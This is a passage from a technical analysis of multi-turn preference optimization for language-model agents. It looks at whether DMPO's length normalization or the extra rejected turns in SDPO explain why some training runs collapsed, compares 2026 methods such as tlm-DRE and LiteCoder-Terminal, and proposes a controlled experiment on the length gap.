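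Differences between the equal-length rows can only come from the choice of turns, since no constant is left over in any of them. Going from one turn to three raises the self-chat goal score by 0.45, more than the 0.37 difference between the last row and GPT-4o's choice. Letting GPT-4o choose the length instead of fixing it at three adds 0.16, which is surprisingly large because GPT-4o chose three turns in 89% of pairs. Ma and colleagues see this gain as support for automatic selection, but it may also indicate how much scores vary by chance.

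If $\log Z$ is positive, DMPO's closed form implies that a loss that ignores this constant separates the chosen and rejected conversations too weakly when the rejected one is longer and too strongly when the chosen one is longer. Training should therefore have been too weak in the runs that collapsed and too strong in the runs that survived, so the leftover constant does not predict that only the first group would collapse.

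A negative $\log Z$ would reverse these directions, but the two errors would still be the same size. With one extra agent turn, the error is a single $\beta \log Z$, which is at most 1 for rewards between 0 and 1. Shifting the target by that amount makes the fitted preferences somewhat wrong, but it is hard to see why it would destroy the agent's ability to speak.

The constant doesn't explain the scores of the surviving runs either. One run pairs a chosen segment of length three with a rejected segment of length one, and another pairs five with three. If these lengths include the partner's messages, the chosen side has exactly one extra agent turn in both runs, which leaves one copy of the constant in each. Yet their self-chat goal scores are 7.77 and 8.07. The runs do differ in relative imbalance, since the chosen side has twice as many agent turns as the rejected side in the first and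 1.5 times as many in the second.

The extra turns on the rejected side explain the collapse better. As with DMPO's uneven weights, the model can lower the loss by making all the recorded text less likely, without learning which side is better. Suppose there is one extra turn of 50 tokens and $\beta = 0.1$. Lowering the log-probability of every token on both sides by 0.1 widens the margin by 0.5 and reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.47. Lowering it by 1 reduces the loss to 0.007. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so the model can keep moving probability from normal sentences to other text.

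When the chosen side is longer, the same shortcut makes all the recorded text more likely instead of less likely. This is far less dangerous because no probability can exceed 1, and it resembles ordinary imitation. The scores fit this explanation well. The agent trained with one rejected turn and three chosen ones scored 7.77 and 3.08 in self-chat and 7.68 and 2.81 with GPT-4o, close to the scores of the agent that only imitated the winning conversations (7.76 and 3.05 in self-chat, 7.65 and 2.88 with GPT-4o).

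The explanation also fits the last row of the table, where some pairs probably have more turns on the rejected side and others on the chosen side. A uniform shift would then lower the loss for some pairs and raise it for others, so it would reduce the overall loss less.

Still, a surplus of rejected turns doesn't always cause a collapse. ETO improved Song and colleagues' agents in ALFWorld, where failed runs should be much longer than expert ones. A collapse can also occur without any obvious difference in the number of turns. In another WebShop experiment, Song and colleagues compared a good and a bad action at the same point of a run, and the agent's average reward fell from 63.1 to 8.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. With a learning rate ten times lower and $\beta$ raised from 0.1 to 0.5, the average reward recovered to 62.8. Song and colleagues suspect that training became unstable because some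 judgements of which action was better were inaccurate.

In that experiment, training failed with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the same settings Ma and colleagues used for SDPO with Llama. Gentler settings might have kept the collapsed runs from failing too. Recording the probabilities of the chosen turns during such a run would be a simple test of the explanation. If they fall along with those of the rejected turns, the model is using the shortcut.

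### Comparisons from 2026

Zhao and colleagues' method, turn-level multiscale density ratio estimation (tlm-DRE), also reweights turns, but by confidence instead of position. A turn gets a weight of 1 if the reference policy gives its tokens an average probability of 0.9 or less, and 0.2 otherwise. The idea is that the model already handles its confident turns well, so training should concentrate on the uncertain ones.

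The method also replaces the DPO loss with one that has separate terms for chosen and rejected runs, so no normalizer has to cancel between them. The rejected term is the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. The ratio can't fall below zero, so lowering a rejected run's probability further soon brings almost no benefit, while lowering the chosen run's probability keeps increasing the loss. This removes the shortcut that could explain SDPO's collapse.

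The experiments with Qwen2.5-7B test the two changes separately. Scores are average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 70.7 | 83.6 | 71.8 | 61.8 |
| ETO | 75.0 | 86.6 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| DPO with turn weights | 74.8 | 87.3 | 72.3 | 63.4 |
| New loss, equal weights | 75.0 | 89.3 | 72.3 | 63.9 |
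| tlm-DRE | 75.5 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 64.5 |

On ScienceWorld's seen tasks, adding turn weights to DPO gains 3.2 points over ETO, compared with DMPO's 3.9-point lead over ETO with Llama-2. The turn weights are based on confidence and would not cancel a constant that every turn adds, so a gain of about this size is possible without removing the normalizer. However, the base models differ, and Zhao and colleagues chose the weight of 0.2 after trying four values on the same tasks whose results they report.

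Zhao and colleagues' comparison with DMPO is misleading evidence against length normalization. For Llama-2 on ALFWorld's seen tasks, they list 68.6 for ETO and 43.3 for DMPO. The DMPO score matches Shi and colleagues' result for noisy pairs, while the ETO score matches the one Song and colleagues published for their own pairs. Plain DPO trained on the same noisy pairs scored 47.4, so the difference due to the loss is 4.1 points, not 25.3. Zhao and colleagues did not train Qwen with DMPO or group results by the difference in length.

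Their loss also shows that length can matter even where no normalizer has to cancel. As printed, it multiplies the chosen side by the reference policy's probability of each confident turn, raised to the power 0.8. This factor is about 0.0003 for ten such turns of 20 tokens with an average token probability of 0.95. Long expert runs would then hardly affect training, unless the code handles them differently.

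In *LiteCoder-Terminal*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used DMPO to train agents that work in the command line. Their expert runs average 27.4 turns, so differences in length could be large. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate these runs. The model then attempted each of 602 tasks twice, and the two attempts formed a pair if one passed more automatic checks than the other.

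Compared with an imitation-only agent, DMPO raised the success rate from 4.78% to 6.10% on Terminal Bench 2.0 and from 21.5% to 23.0% on Terminal Bench Pro. On Terminal Bench 1.0 the rate fell slightly, from 14.69% to 14.38%. The imitation-only agent's reported spread over four runs on Terminal Bench 2.0 was 1.83 points, which is larger than the 1.32-point gain. Peng and colleagues justify DMPO by arguing that standard DPO ignores the changing states of a conversation, but they compare DMPO only with imitation. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence that preference training helps in this setting, and it provides no evidence that dividing by length helps.

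### Changing only the length gap

None of these experiments changes only the difference in length while keeping the pairs and the turn weights fixed. A simulated shop with fixed pages would make this possible. Developers could take one set of branched pairs that all run to a real end, then insert 0, 5 or 10 forced clicks (clicks on pages with only one option) into some of the rejected conversations. If the loss leaves out the tokens of these clicks, every real decision keeps its weight.

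Under the policy penalty, the extra clicks add no leftover normalizer, so the trained agents should score about the same. Developers could test directly for a harmful constant by adding $c\,(T_w - T_l)$ inside the sigmoid and tuning $c$ on separate validation tasks. If the leftover normalizer harms training, this correction should improve the scores, with larger gains as the number of clicks grows.

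A second round would include the clicks' tokens in the loss. If scores fall only in this round, the cause is the extra text that training makes less likely, not the constant. Inserting the same clicks into the chosen conversations instead would show whether the harm is as one-sided as it was in SDPO.
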